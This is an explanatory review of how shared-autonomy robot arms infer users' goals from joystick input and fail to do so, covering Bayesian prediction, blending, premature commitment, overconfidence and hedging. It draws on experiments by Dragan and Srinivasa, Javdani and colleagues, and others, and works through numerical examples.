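# Observed Failures of Goal Inference in Assistance Experiments

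## How an assistant infers a goal and acts on it

Goal inference means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from their actions, words or surroundings. An assistant that relies on it watches how the person begins a task, estimates the goal and starts to help while the task is under way, without waiting for complete instructions. Most of the experiments that record failures of this kind of help use a robot arm and a joystick.

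*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces the idea to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began to speak of "shared control" in the early 1970s, and the term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. Some writers have tried to distinguish the two terms, but the survey treats them as interchangeable. In shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's own actions together determine what the robot does. Its most common application in the survey is assistive robotics, which includes robotic arms for people with limited use of their own.

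### The typical experiment

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which participants steered a robot arm towards one of several objects, and the robot was not told which one. In the first, ten people used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. In the second, 23 able-bodied people from the local community tried to position a fork above one of three bites of food on a plate. They said aloud which bite they wanted so that the experimenters could check whether the fork reached it.

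The main argument for assistance is that a joystick can't control all of a robot hand's movements at once. The hand can move in three directions, rotate about three axes, and open and close, which makes seven things to control. *In Time and Space* (2023) notes that standard input devices mostly control two at a time. Users therefore switch between modes, so the stick moves the hand in one mode and turns the wrist in another. The feeding experiment had three modes, each controlling two directions.

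Switching modes takes time and attention. In 2016 Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, timed six able-bodied people as they used an arm to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. Participants spent 17.4% of the time changing modes, with the arm at rest. Each made more than 100 switches on average in about half an hour, and they did not become significantly quicker at it. This was a small sample of novices, but three people who used such an arm every day at home also complained about switching. They said eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. Newer designs have not replaced mode switching, which *Point and Go* (2025) still describes as the current control standard.

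In direct teleoperation, the person commands every movement and the robot adds nothing. This is the usual baseline, and an experiment without it can rank assistants against each other but can't show whether any of them is better than no assistance. The grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues has this limit because it compared only two assistants. Their feeding experiment added direct teleoperation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose a bite by itself. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the 12 participants had about the same success and took about as long with the new assistant as with direct teleoperation, but they spent less time working the joystick.

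Experiments usually measure completion time, success rate, amount of joystick input, number of mode switches, and participants' ratings of workload, control and liking. The groups are small. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants among the surveyed papers with more than two.

### Inferring the goal

The assistant begins with a list of goals it considers possible, called the goal set, and a starting probability for each. To learn from joystick inputs, it needs a model of how people steer. The common choice assumes that the person tries to reach the goal efficiently but with some noise, so wasteful inputs are possible but less likely than efficient ones. In the version that Javdani and colleagues use, the probability of a series of inputs given a goal falls exponentially as its cost for that goal rises. Their cost function reflects the observation that users move fast when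 far from the target and slow down near it to line up the hand.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around. It starts from how likely an input would be under each goal and gives the probability of each goal after the input:

P(goal | input) = P(input | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals on the list)

In an example with two cups, A and B, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that each is the goal. Fu and colleagues score the person's input by the cosine of the angle between it and the action the assistant would take for a given goal. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The likelihood of the input for that goal is proportional to exp(β × (cosine + 1)), where β is a constant the designers choose.

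In this example, β is 2. The person's push is about 26 degrees off the action for cup A (a cosine of 0.9) and 60 degrees off the action for cup B (a cosine of 0.5). The likelihoods are proportional to exp(3.8), or 44.7, for A and exp(3.0), or 20.1, for B. If the cups start out equally likely, the push raises the probability of A to 44.7 ÷ (44.7 + 20.1), or about 0.69. A second identical push raises it to about 0.83, and a third to about 0.92.

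The result depends heavily on β, which expresses how closely the designers expect people to steer towards what they want. The same three pushes raise the probability of cup A only to 0.77 when β is 1, while a single push raises it to 0.88 when β is 5. A probability of 0.92 for cup A is therefore conditional on people steering in the way the model assumes, and the assistant will not necessarily be right 92 times in 100.

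People's inputs often do not point towards their goal. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants moved the arm one joint at a time, which breaks a reach into pieces that need not point at the object. Control modes have a similar effect, because a person whose joystick currently controls only height cannot push towards a cup that is ahead and to the left. Successive inputs are not independent evidence either, because a hand that has drifted to one side tends to stay there for a moment. Fu and colleagues average the input over one second before scoring it, and they cap the probability of any goal at 0.95 to keep the robot from becoming overconfident. In the two-cup example, the cap would take effect at the fourth push.

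The robot's help can also distort the evidence about the person's goal. Once the robot starts moving the hand towards cup A, a method that attributes that movement to the person assigns A a still higher probability. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by computing the probabilities from the joystick inputs alone. They still assume that the person has one fixed goal and steers without regard to what the robot does. The second assumption is doubtful, since people react to a moving arm. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, participants steered less precisely when the robot took over eagerly, which made their goal harder to predict. The same researchers' longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), lists this loop between prediction and behaviour among the open problems.

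A cruder predictor selects the object nearest to where the person is currently steering, regardless of how they got there. Dragan and Srinivasa used recorded data from eight users to compare it with a predictor that also uses the starting point. The second predictor identified the right object for a significantly larger part of each movement. The trials favoured it because the target was always the farther of two objects, but Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that it would still have done better after a correction for this.

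### Acting on the guess

A probability does not move an arm. The assistant must work out an action for the goal, and some rule must then decide how much of the executed movement comes from the person and how much from the assistant. Roboticists call this rule arbitration. *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks* gives the customary order: the robot first recognises the person's intention and only afterwards decides how much to assist. The standard rule is a weighted average:

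executed action = (1 − α) × user input + α × assistant action

The blending weight α is the assistant's share of control, from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). If the person steers the hand straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second while the assistant steers it left at the same speed, an α of 0.1 moves the hand ahead at 9 centimetres per second and left at 1, and an α of 0.5 moves it at 5 in each direction.

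If the two commands are exactly opposed and α is 0.5, the hand stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get it moving again by giving a different input, except in contrived cases where the assistant either counters every possible input with exactly the force needed to cancel it, or holds full control and commands no motion. The proof does not address how much effort this may take or how annoying it may be.

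Javdani and colleagues' system, like some others, does not average the person's command with the robot's action. It executes the command in full and adds the robot's action to it, so the person's input never shrinks, although the robot's action may still oppose it.

Assistants also differ in when they act on a guess. Some take over once the person gives a signal or the probability of one goal passes a threshold. At that point, α jumps to 1 and the robot completes the task. CASPER, an assistant that Fu and colleagues used for comparison, works this way. A model that interprets images and text infers which object the person means to handle and how, and the robot carries out the whole action after the intent is confirmed.

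Other assistants blend their commands with the person's once they are confident. Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence by closeness to the predicted object, as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Their "timid" setting raised α with confidence but stopped short of full control, while their "aggressive" setting took full control once confidence passed a threshold. Fu and colleagues are more cautious than either, keeping α at 0 until one goal has a probability above 0.8 and then raising it only to 0.1, so that the person can always override the robot.

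A third possibility is hedging, which means helping with several goals at once. For example, if both cups are in front of the hand, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants.

These choices matter as much as the inference. With a threshold of 0.8 in the two-cup example, the robot doesn't help after one push, because the probability of cup A is only 0.69. The second push raises it to 0.83, and the robot begins to help. A robot that takes over at this point drives all the way to cup A, even though it estimates about a one-in-six chance that the person wanted cup B. A robot with α at 0.1 makes the same guess from the same evidence, but if it is wrong, the person still supplies nine tenths of the movement and can steer to cup B against a slight pull.

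### Where help can fail

Fu and colleagues divide the assistant's work into listing the likely goals, inferring which one the person has, and turning that goal into actions. Arbitration follows these steps, and an earlier survey summarised by Hagenow and colleagues adds communication, which is how the robot shows what it is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants asked for this too, with one commenting that assistance was good if you could tell that the robot was doing the right thing. The question of whether the person wants help comes before all of these steps.

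An *inference error* occurs when the goal set lacks the person's goal or when the assistant picks the wrong goal from it. An *action error* occurs when the assistant has the right goal but pursues it badly or in a way the person does not want. An *interaction-design error* is a flaw in how the person and the assistant share control, how the person can override the assistant, or what the person sees. *Unwanted help* occurs when the assistant helps effectively with the right goal, but the person wanted to do or decide the thing themselves.

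| Step | A failure with the two cups | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to help | The person wanted to pick up the cup unaided | Unwanted help |
| Listing the goals | The person is reaching for a spoon that is not on the list | Inference error |
| Choosing among them | The person wants cup B and the robot settles on cup A | Inference error |
| Planning the action | The robot grips the right cup by the rim when the person wants it by the handle | Action error |
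| Sharing control | The robot heads for the right cup, but α is so high that the person cannot slow it down | Interaction-design error |
| Showing intent | The person cannot tell which cup the arm is approaching and stops to watch | Interaction-design error |

The two inference errors can look alike to the assistant. Its probabilities for the listed goals always add up to 1, so three pushes towards an unlisted spoon just beyond cup A would give cup A the same probability, 0.92, as three pushes towards the cup itself.

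Arbitration can also produce a failure that neither party would have produced alone. Javdani and colleagues point out that blending combines two decisions without checking the resulting action. If a vase stands between the hand and the cup, the person might steer around it to the left while the robot plans to pass on the right. Both routes are safe, but averaging them sends the hand into the vase. This is an interaction-design error, because the robot inferred the right goal and its own plan was sound.

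Other cases fall under more than one heading. When a robot takes over at a probability of 0.83 and drives to the wrong cup, its prediction was wrong, but most of the damage comes from the rule that gave it full control on evidence of that strength. A better predictor would reduce how often this happens, and a lower α would reduce the damage when it does. Researchers can separate some of these causes with a known-goal test, in which they give the assistant the person's true goal and check whether the failure remains.

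An assistant can give unwanted help even when it guesses the goal correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa describe arbitration as a compromise between over-assisting, which they define as providing unwanted assistance, and failing to provide needed assistance. For someone who wants to pick up the cup without help, the right value of α is 0, even if the assistant is certain which cup they want.

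## Committing too early to the wrong goal

Premature commitment means acting for one goal before the evidence justifies the risk of being wrong. Whether an action is premature depends on how probable the goal is and how serious a mistake would be. Driving all the way to cup A when its probability is 0.83 may therefore be premature, but pulling slightly towards it on the same evidence is not, because a slight pull is easy to correct if it is wrong.

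An assistant can also guess correctly but too late to help, as when a robot recognises that cup A is the goal only when the hand is about to close around it. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, ran several prediction methods in the background while 12 novices steered a robot arm by joystick without assistance. Help would have started significantly later with a method that considered only the distance to each object than with the others. On a set of recorded movements by an expert, the same method was confidently wrong least often, mainly because it was seldom confident.

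### An experiment with deliberate mistakes

To measure the harm of premature commitment, Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately made the robot predict the wrong goal. Eight students, four men and four women, controlled a robot called HERB through a tracking system that used the pose of their arm as the command. They always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table.

In half of the trials, the experimenters told the robot which object the participant was reaching for. In the other half, the robot headed for whichever object was closest to the participant's arm. At the start this was always the wrong object, and the robot changed course only after the participant's arm was closer to the correct one. Dragan and Srinivasa arranged the objects so that participants could only just correct the mistake.

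Dragan and Srinivasa also varied task difficulty and compared the timid assistant, which never took full control, with the aggressive one, which could. The target was well within the interface's reach on easy tasks and at the limit of that reach on hard ones. Each participant tried both assistants on all four types of task, for a total of 64 trials. Everyone first practised without assistance, and the researchers used the results to adjust for differences in skill.

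The average trial lasted about 28 seconds. On average, wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, hard tasks added 22.9 seconds, and the aggressive assistant was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one. All three differences were statistically significant, but they do not simply add up because each averages over very different trials. In particular, the effect of aggressive assistance depended on whether the prediction was right, and this interaction was also significant.

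| Task | Faster assistant | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, prediction right | About equal | Split |
| Easy, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, prediction right | Aggressive, for every participant | Aggressive, for every participant |
| Hard, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |

Participants rated their preferences on a seven-point scale, and these mostly followed the difference in time (a correlation of 0.66). Some preferences were stronger than the times would suggest. On hard tasks where the prediction was wrong, a few people strongly preferred the timid assistant although it had not saved them much more time than it saved others. Dragan and Srinivasa's shorter account of the same experiment, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, adds that participants who had seen the robot make a mistake no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from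 its motion whether it was right. A wrong commitment may therefore reduce trust beyond the trial in which it happens. This may also have affected the ratings of the aggressive assistant on tasks where it was right, since the same people rated both.

Eight students are too few to give precise estimates. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the aggressive assistant to do best on hard tasks with a right prediction and the timid one to do best on easy tasks with a wrong prediction. The test for a joint effect of all three factors gave a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that a larger sample would strengthen the result. The advantage of aggressive help on hard tasks with a right prediction is less likely to be due to chance. If the assistants were equally fast, all eight participants would be faster with the same one in only about one in 128 experiments.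 The size of the time saving for other users is much less certain.

### How often the robot can afford to be wrong

The 19.4-second disadvantage of aggressive assistance comes from an experiment designed so that the robot was wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa warn against concluding from it that timid assistance is better in general. They estimate from the same data that aggressive assistance is faster overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases.

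This estimate can be read as a bet with two outcomes. If the prediction is right, aggressive help saves some time compared with timid help, and if it is wrong, it loses some. At the break-even point, the expected saving equals the expected loss:

0.84 × saving = 0.16 × loss

loss ÷ saving = 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25

A wrong commitment therefore loses about 5.25 times as much time as a right one saves. When the robot is wrong half the time, the average disadvantage of 19.4 seconds is half the difference between the loss and the saving, so the difference is 38.8 seconds. With a ratio of 5.25, a right commitment saves about 9 seconds and a wrong one loses about 48. An aggressive assistant that is wrong in 10% of cases would then save about 3 seconds per task on average, and one that is wrong in 30% of cases would lose about 8.

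These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The calculation assumes that every right commitment saves the same amount and every wrong one loses the same amount, but the experiment suggests otherwise. When the robot was right, aggressive help saved almost nothing on easy tasks, so nearly all the saving must come from hard ones. The 16% figure therefore applies to an equal mix of easy and hard tasks. Taking over may not be worthwhile on easy tasks at any error rate. On hard tasks, it could still be worthwhile when the robot is wrong more than 16% of the time, unless its mistakes also lose much more there.

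The calculation also counts only time. Some participants would have accepted a slower assistant to keep control, and a person who has lost trust in the robot may behave differently, which would change both the saving and the loss. The calculation compares against timid assistance rather than no assistance. Jain and Argall write that help towards the wrong goal is most often worse than no help. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it by comparing deliberately wrong help with direct teleoperation.

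With these reservations, the bet gives a rule for a single decision. If a mistake does 5.25 times as much harm as a success does good, the robot should take over only when the probability of the goal is above 0.84. In the two-cup example, the probability of cup A was 0.83 after two pushes and 0.92 after three. Taking over after the second push would be slightly too early, but after the third it would do more good than harm on average. This holds only if the robot is right 92 times in 100 when it gives a probability of 0.92, and many assistants' probabilities don't match how often they are right.

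### Where overconfidence comes from

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, the robot's confidence depended only on the distance to the predicted object, even if another object was equally close. Suppose that confidence reaches 0 at a distance of one metre, and the hand is 20 centimetres from cup A and 25 centimetres from cup B. Confidence in cup A is then 0.80, but confidence in cup B would be only 0.05 lower, at 0.75. Jain and Argall avoid this problem by defining confidence as the gap between the two most probable goals and giving no help when the gap is below 0.30.

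Distance also ignores where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa call a predictor of this kind "amnesic". The one that did better on their recordings, which they call memory-based, compares the route through the hand's current position with the shortest route from the start to each goal. A long detour makes a goal unlikely. In the simplest version, the probability of a goal is proportional to

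exp(−(length so far + shortest remaining length − shortest total length) ÷ s)

where s determines how strongly the method penalises detours.

For example, cup A might be 20 centimetres ahead and 20 to the right, and cup B 60 centimetres straight ahead. The hand has moved 25 centimetres straight ahead. It is now about 21 centimetres from cup A and 35 from cup B, so the amnesic predictor picks cup A. But the hand's path so far would add a detour of about 17 centimetres to a reach for cup A, and nothing to a reach for cup B. If s is 10 centimetres and the cups started out equally likely, the probability that the person wants cup B is 0.85.

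The amnesic predictor sometimes found the right object only at the end of the movement. Memory helps avoid such delays, but it causes errors when people change goals. When Jain and Argall asked novices to switch goals partway through some trials, the memory-based method often assigned high probability to the wrong goal because it still counted their earlier movements as evidence for the goal they had abandoned.

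Objects in a line are difficult for both kinds of predictor. If cup B stands directly behind cup A, a straight movement towards one is also straight towards the other, and memory-based prediction gives them equal probabilities until the hand reaches cup A. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a small sideways drift then makes the predictor favour the farther object, because the same drift adds more length to a shorter route. With the cups 30 and 60 centimetres away, a drift of 3 centimetres at the 15-centimetre mark adds about 0.6 centimetres to the route to cup A and 0.4 to the route to cup B. This difference is hardly evidence for either cup, and a predictor that reports only the most likely goal would hide that the two are almost equally likely.

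Dragan and Srinivasa suggest giving nearer objects a higher starting probability when objects are in a line. But too strong a preference for near objects causes the opposite error. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found this in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, when they searched for failures in Javdani and colleagues' system. They simulated a user steering an arm towards one of several bottles, and used a search algorithm to vary the bottles' positions and the noise in the user's inputs. A trial failed if the arm did not reach the right bottle within ten seconds. Some failures were unsurprising, such as when noisy inputs led the arm to the wrong bottle. But when one bottle stood closely behind another, the arm stopped at the front one even though the user steered almost perfectly towards the back one.

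The cause was the part of the system's cost function that allows for users slowing down near their target. It reduces the cost of a goal when the hand is close to it. As the hand passed the front bottle, this reduction led the system to rate that bottle as far more probable than the one behind it. The robot then pulled towards the front bottle strongly enough to cancel the simulated user's input, though a real user could have broken free by pushing as hard as possible. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the reduction, the arm reached the correct bottle.

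Their search looked for failures, so it does not measure how often people would encounter them, but they reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a joystick. They recommend making the zone of reduced cost smaller when objects are closer together. A later study, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), found no time-outs once the distance between the objects exceeded a certain value.

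A predictor can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence several times. In the two-cup example, each push multiplied the odds in favour of cup A by about 2.2. But a computer reads the joystick many times a second. If it takes ten readings during a one-second push and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 2.2 ten times and arrives at a probability of 0.9997 for cup A. If the push was a single decision, the ten readings contain no more information than one, and the probability should be 0.69.

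*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that this problem is built into the usual method of updating probabilities. The assistant keeps a running total of the evidence for each goal, so if a person pushes constantly towards one goal, its lead grows without limit. If they then change their mind, they must push towards the new goal in proportion to the effort they already put into the old one. After ten seconds of steering towards cup A, ten equally clear seconds of steering towards cup B would only make the cups equally probable again.

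Aronson and Short propose letting old evidence fade by multiplying the running total by a number k, between 0 and 1, before adding each new reading. If k is 0.5 in the two-cup example, the probability of cup A never rises above 0.83, however long the push lasts. They derived this mathematically and left tests with users for later.

Jain and Argall get a similar result by assuming a 10% chance at every step that the person has switched goals, which makes the probability of cup A level off at about 0.92. Their method also uses the hand's position and the person's joystick commands. When novices in their study changed goals, it gave significantly better probabilities than the memory-based method.

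### Raising the confidence threshold

The robot could avoid committing too early by waiting until it is more confident. This works if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that predictions with a probability of 0.84 are right about 84% of the time. *When to Act* (2026) tested this kind of rule on a system that predicts people's intentions for assistive robots. When the system acted on every prediction, it was right about 40% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold for acting made it act less often but more accurately. The paper treats this trade-off as acceptable because a missed chance to help only leaves the device following the person, while help at the wrong moment could make the person lose their balance. If predictions near and above the threshold are well calibrated, the threshold is also an approximate minimum for the accuracy of the predictions the system acts on.

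Without calibration, raising the threshold can do little to prevent early commitment. In the example with ten joystick readings a second, the probability of cup A passes 0.84 at the third reading and 0.99 at the sixth. Raising the threshold from 0.84 to 0.99 therefore delays the robot by only three tenths of a second, and the person is still in the middle of the same push when it commits.

A threshold based on distance has a similar weakness. If confidence falls to 0 at one metre, a threshold of 0.7 lets the robot take over when the hand is 30 centimetres from the predicted object, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it wait until the hand is 10 centimetres away. The higher threshold gives the person more time to show that they want something else. But someone reaching for the back bottle may well pass within 10 centimetres of the front one, and the robot would then take over with higher confidence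 in the wrong goal.

A predictor can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in the cases that matter. For example, a memory-based predictor calibrated on people who never change their minds could give accurate probabilities for them, but it would be overconfident about Jain and Argall's participants after they switched goals. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research from predicting a single target to representing how uncertain the prediction is, but this helps only if the uncertainty rises in cases like these.

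Waiting has a drawback even for a well-calibrated assistant, because the person works without help in the meantime. The right threshold therefore depends on how large the loss from a wrong guess is relative to the saving from a correct one. The rule of 0.84 follows from a loss 5.25 times the saving. If the loss were 20 times the saving, the threshold would be about 0.95, and if the two were equal, it would be 0.5. The loss is greatest when the assistant takes over completely, as CASPER does. Participants in the 2026 experiment by Fu and colleagues complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

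Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong guess by giving the robot less control at first. Jain and Argall's assistant began to help when the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals exceeded 0.30, which with two goals means the likelier one had a probability above 0.65. Its share of control then grew with the gap but never exceeded 0.70. Participants finished their tasks significantly faster with this assistant than with direct teleoperation, although it started to help at a probability far below 0.84. Jain and Argall did not test a sudden takeover on the same tasks, so we don't know how much the gradual increase helped.

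## Helping towards several goals at once

A robot that hedges chooses actions that help with several possible goals, weighted by their probability, so it can start helping before it is confident about any one of them.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) developed a widely used form of hedging in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. The method combines the cost of reaching each goal into one expected cost and looks for the action that minimizes it.

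### Weighing an action against every goal

The cost could be the remaining time or distance. For each goal on the list, the robot works out the total remaining cost if it took a certain action now and then pursued that goal as efficiently as possible. It multiplies each cost by the probability of the goal and adds up the results:

expected cost of an action = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal) × remaining cost for that goal if the robot takes the action now

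The best action has the lowest expected cost. The robot's hand can move in too many directions to compare them all, so the robot moves it in the direction in which the expected cost falls fastest.

Suppose cups A and B are both 30 centimetres ahead of the hand, with A 28 centimetres to the left and B 28 centimetres to the right, and the cost function is the remaining distance. The table shows how many centimetres a one-centimetre move reduces that distance by.

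| Direction of the move | Saving if the goal is A | Saving if the goal is B | Expected saving, P(A) = 0.5 | Expected saving, P(A) = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.68 | −0.69 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Straight towards A | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Ahead, 20 degrees to the left | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

When the person is equally likely to want either cup, moving left helps with cup A about as much as it hurts with cup B. Moving ahead saves 0.73 centimetres whichever cup the person wants. A robot that drove straight towards cup A would save more if the person wanted cup A, but almost nothing if they wanted cup B.

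In the earlier two-cup example, the first push raised the probability of cup A to 0.69, which makes the best course about 20 degrees left of straight ahead. At a probability of 0.83 it would be 32 degrees, and at 0.92 it would be 38 degrees, while cup A lies at 43 degrees. The robot therefore turns gradually towards the likelier cup as evidence accumulates, with no threshold at which it commits to one.

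Hedging helps less when the goals require opposite movements. If the hand is directly between the two cups, every move towards one is a move away from the other. Javdani and colleagues show that the assistance then grows in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, much as in ordinary blending.

Most objects can be gripped in more than one way, and the robot plans around only the easiest grip for each object. This assumes that a person who wants the cup would accept any of its possible grips. Hedging between objects therefore does not prevent action errors such as taking the right cup by the rim when the person wants it by the handle.

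### Why the robot never tries to find out

An ideal assistant would sometimes take a small detour to learn what the person wants. To decide when a detour is worthwhile, it would have to consider every input the person might give next, how each would change the probabilities of the possible goals, and what it should do after that. Robotics researchers describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which something relevant is hidden. Here only the goal is hidden, but computing an exact solution is still generally infeasible. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that choosing optimally is extremely hard to compute even for an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject.

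Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will learn the goal at the next moment. It can then calculate the cost for each goal separately, as if the robot knew that goal from then on. The assumption also removes any reason to look for information, because a detour adds cost now and can only reveal what the robot expects to learn anyway a moment later. An earlier planner by Hauser, which also weighed all the goals, made the opposite assumption that no more information would arrive. It updated its plan when information did arrive, but it had no reason to seek any either.

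The assumption is false, but Javdani and colleagues argue that it does little harm in this setting. They expect the person to steer continuously, which gives the robot information it doesn't have to seek. In other fields, similar approximations have done about as well as methods that deliberately seek information, provided that information was easy to get. Javdani and colleagues also expect users to be frustrated if the robot treats them as an oracle.

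How well this argument works depends on where the objects are. In the two-cup layout, the directions to the cups are 86 degrees apart at the start and 124 degrees apart after the hand has moved 15 centimetres forward, so moving forward helps with both cups and also makes the person's next push easier to interpret. But if the cups are in a line, moving forward doesn't help the robot tell which one the person wants.

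### The feeding experiment

The clearest evidence for hedging comes from Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment. They compared hedging with direct teleoperation, blending and full autonomy, and excluded one of the 23 participants. The blending assistant helped only when it was confident about which bite the user wanted.

The predictor usually reached its confidence threshold too late. It was below the threshold for 69% of the execution time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach it. With hedging, people finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average and used less joystick input than with blending.

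The predictor was probably only part of the reason for the long wait. Until it became confident, participants had to steer and switch modes without help, so they produced evidence of their goals slowly. A confidence threshold can therefore delay the evidence the assistant needs to reach it.

Participants said the robot helped most at the beginning, when it turned the fork to the right angle and brought it close to all the bites. This was also the slowest part of the task. The task suits hedging unusually well because the fork needs much the same preparation for each bite and all three bites are on one plate. The experiment is good evidence that hedging helps when goals share a long first stage, but hedging would probably save less time if the objects were scattered around a room.

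Participants felt less in control with hedging than with direct teleoperation. They also ranked direct teleoperation above both blending and full autonomy, but with 22 participants, these differences were not statistically significant. The rankings don't establish that people preferred manual control, but they also don't support the idea that people like any assistance better than none. Another disadvantage of full autonomy was that the robot chose the food.

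In the earlier grasping study, participants also worked faster with hedging but tended to prefer blending. Fontaine and Nikolaidis take Javdani and colleagues' results to mean that blending gives users more control and that users prefer it for simple tasks. This is plausible, since a person who can easily pick up a block has little to gain from a robot that starts early.

### What hedging costs the user

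A hedging robot can move without input from the person. In one example from Javdani and colleagues, the person doesn't touch the joystick, and the hand moves to the position with the lowest expected cost while the goal probabilities stay the same. A person who lets go of the joystick to think may therefore see the arm leave the place where they stopped it. A blending assistant would stay still in this situation as long as its confidence was below the threshold.

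This behaviour arises because the system, to keep its cost calculation simple, assumes that the person will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone. This assumption makes the system less dependent on an accurate model of the person, but it also gives the robot no reason to wait for them. The framework lets designers add a cost for departing from the person's command. A high cost would keep the arm closer to what the person asked for, but would also remove some of the early help that made hedging fast.

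The method also assumes that people steer as if the robot weren't helping. In experiments separate from their mathematical work on fading evidence, Aronson and Short (2024) found that people consistently and intentionally change how they steer when assisted. Participants noticed when the assistance changed and worked out strategies to improve their scores. When people steer to make use of the robot's movement or compensate for it, their input may not point towards their goal, so the robot can infer the wrong one.

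Hedging can also lead the arm to the wrong object. The system that stopped at the front bottle when the simulated user wanted the one behind it used hindsight optimization. Fontaine and Nikolaidis discovered this failure with MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that collects many different failures. They wanted a range of failures because the single worst case would be something like a user who constantly pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen.

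MAP-Elites sorts scenarios into a grid. In one version, the axes were the distance between two bottles and how far the simulated user's route strayed from a straight line. For each cell, the algorithm keeps the scenario in which the arm took longest to reach the right bottle. It then makes small random changes to the kept scenarios, simulates the results, and saves any that fill an empty cell or take longer than the one already there. Each search simulated 10,000 scenarios and took about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer.

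In this version, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid on average, compared with 48% for random sampling. Random sampling mostly produced moderately noisy users and rarely produced one who steered almost perfectly. The most surprising failure involved such a user, so an ordinary simulation could easily have missed it.

The simulated user's steering also contributed to the failure. In pilot tests, Fontaine and Nikolaidis had noticed that people push hard to correct the robot and then ease off as it takes over, so they made the simulated user push more gently when close to the next point on the planned route. At the front bottle, this push was too weak to overcome the robot's pull.

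The failure shows a general limit of hedging. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the front bottle, the expected cost is almost the same as the cost for that bottle alone, so the robot acts as though it had committed to that bottle. Weighing all the goals protects the person only while the probabilities reflect real uncertainty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest penalising actions that would make the robot very confident in a single goal, or allowing for the chance that the person switches goals, as Jain and Argall did. They did not test how users would respond to such a cautious assistant.

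The same search method also confirmed that blending can average two safe routes around an obstacle into a collision, even when the simulated user steers almost perfectly. The hedging system avoided these collisions because, in that comparison, it used the joystick only as evidence about the goal and left the movement to the robot's own planner, which meant the user gave up direct control. A system that adds the robot's movement to the person's command isn't guaranteed to avoid collisions, because the sum of two safe movements can hit an obstacle.

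### Movements that reveal the goal

Some assistants actively try to learn the goal. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes one that moves to positions where the person's next input should be especially informative. It balances these moves against progress towards the goal it has inferred.

They tested this assistant on people who were multitasking, and compared it with direct teleoperation and with an assistant that only pursued the inferred goal. With either assistant, the system's estimate settled on the user's goal significantly faster than with direct teleoperation, and users finished significantly faster. Neither assistant was better than the other in every respect. Multitasking is a sensible test for this approach because hindsight optimization relies on continuous input, and a distracted person may give the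 robot little.

Moving to gain information is worthwhile only if the new position makes the goals much easier to tell apart. If two cups are in a line, 30 and 60 centimetres ahead of the hand, a sidestep of 10 centimetres adds about 11 or 12 centimetres to the person's total route, and the directions to the cups are then only 9 degrees apart. Under the steering model from the two-cup example, a perfectly aimed push towards cup A would raise the probability that cup A is the goal from 0.50 to just 0.51, so the robot would learn almost nothing from the detour.

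In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) avoid detours by changing what the joystick controls. Suppose two cups are at the same height, one on the left and one on the right. The robot can learn little about which cup the person wants while the joystick controls up-and-down movement, but a single push may be enough when it controls sideways movement.

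At the person's request, the system simulates a movement in each direction of each control mode and predicts how the goal probabilities would change. It then switches to the mode in which one goal would stand out most clearly from the rest. The person still makes every movement that reveals the goal.

Eight people tried this with a robot arm, using either a two-axis joystick or a head array (three switches in a headrest). In one task they reached for one of five objects, and in the other they poured out a cup and put it down in one of two places. The robot blended its own movements with theirs throughout. In the comparison condition, participants switched all the modes themselves.

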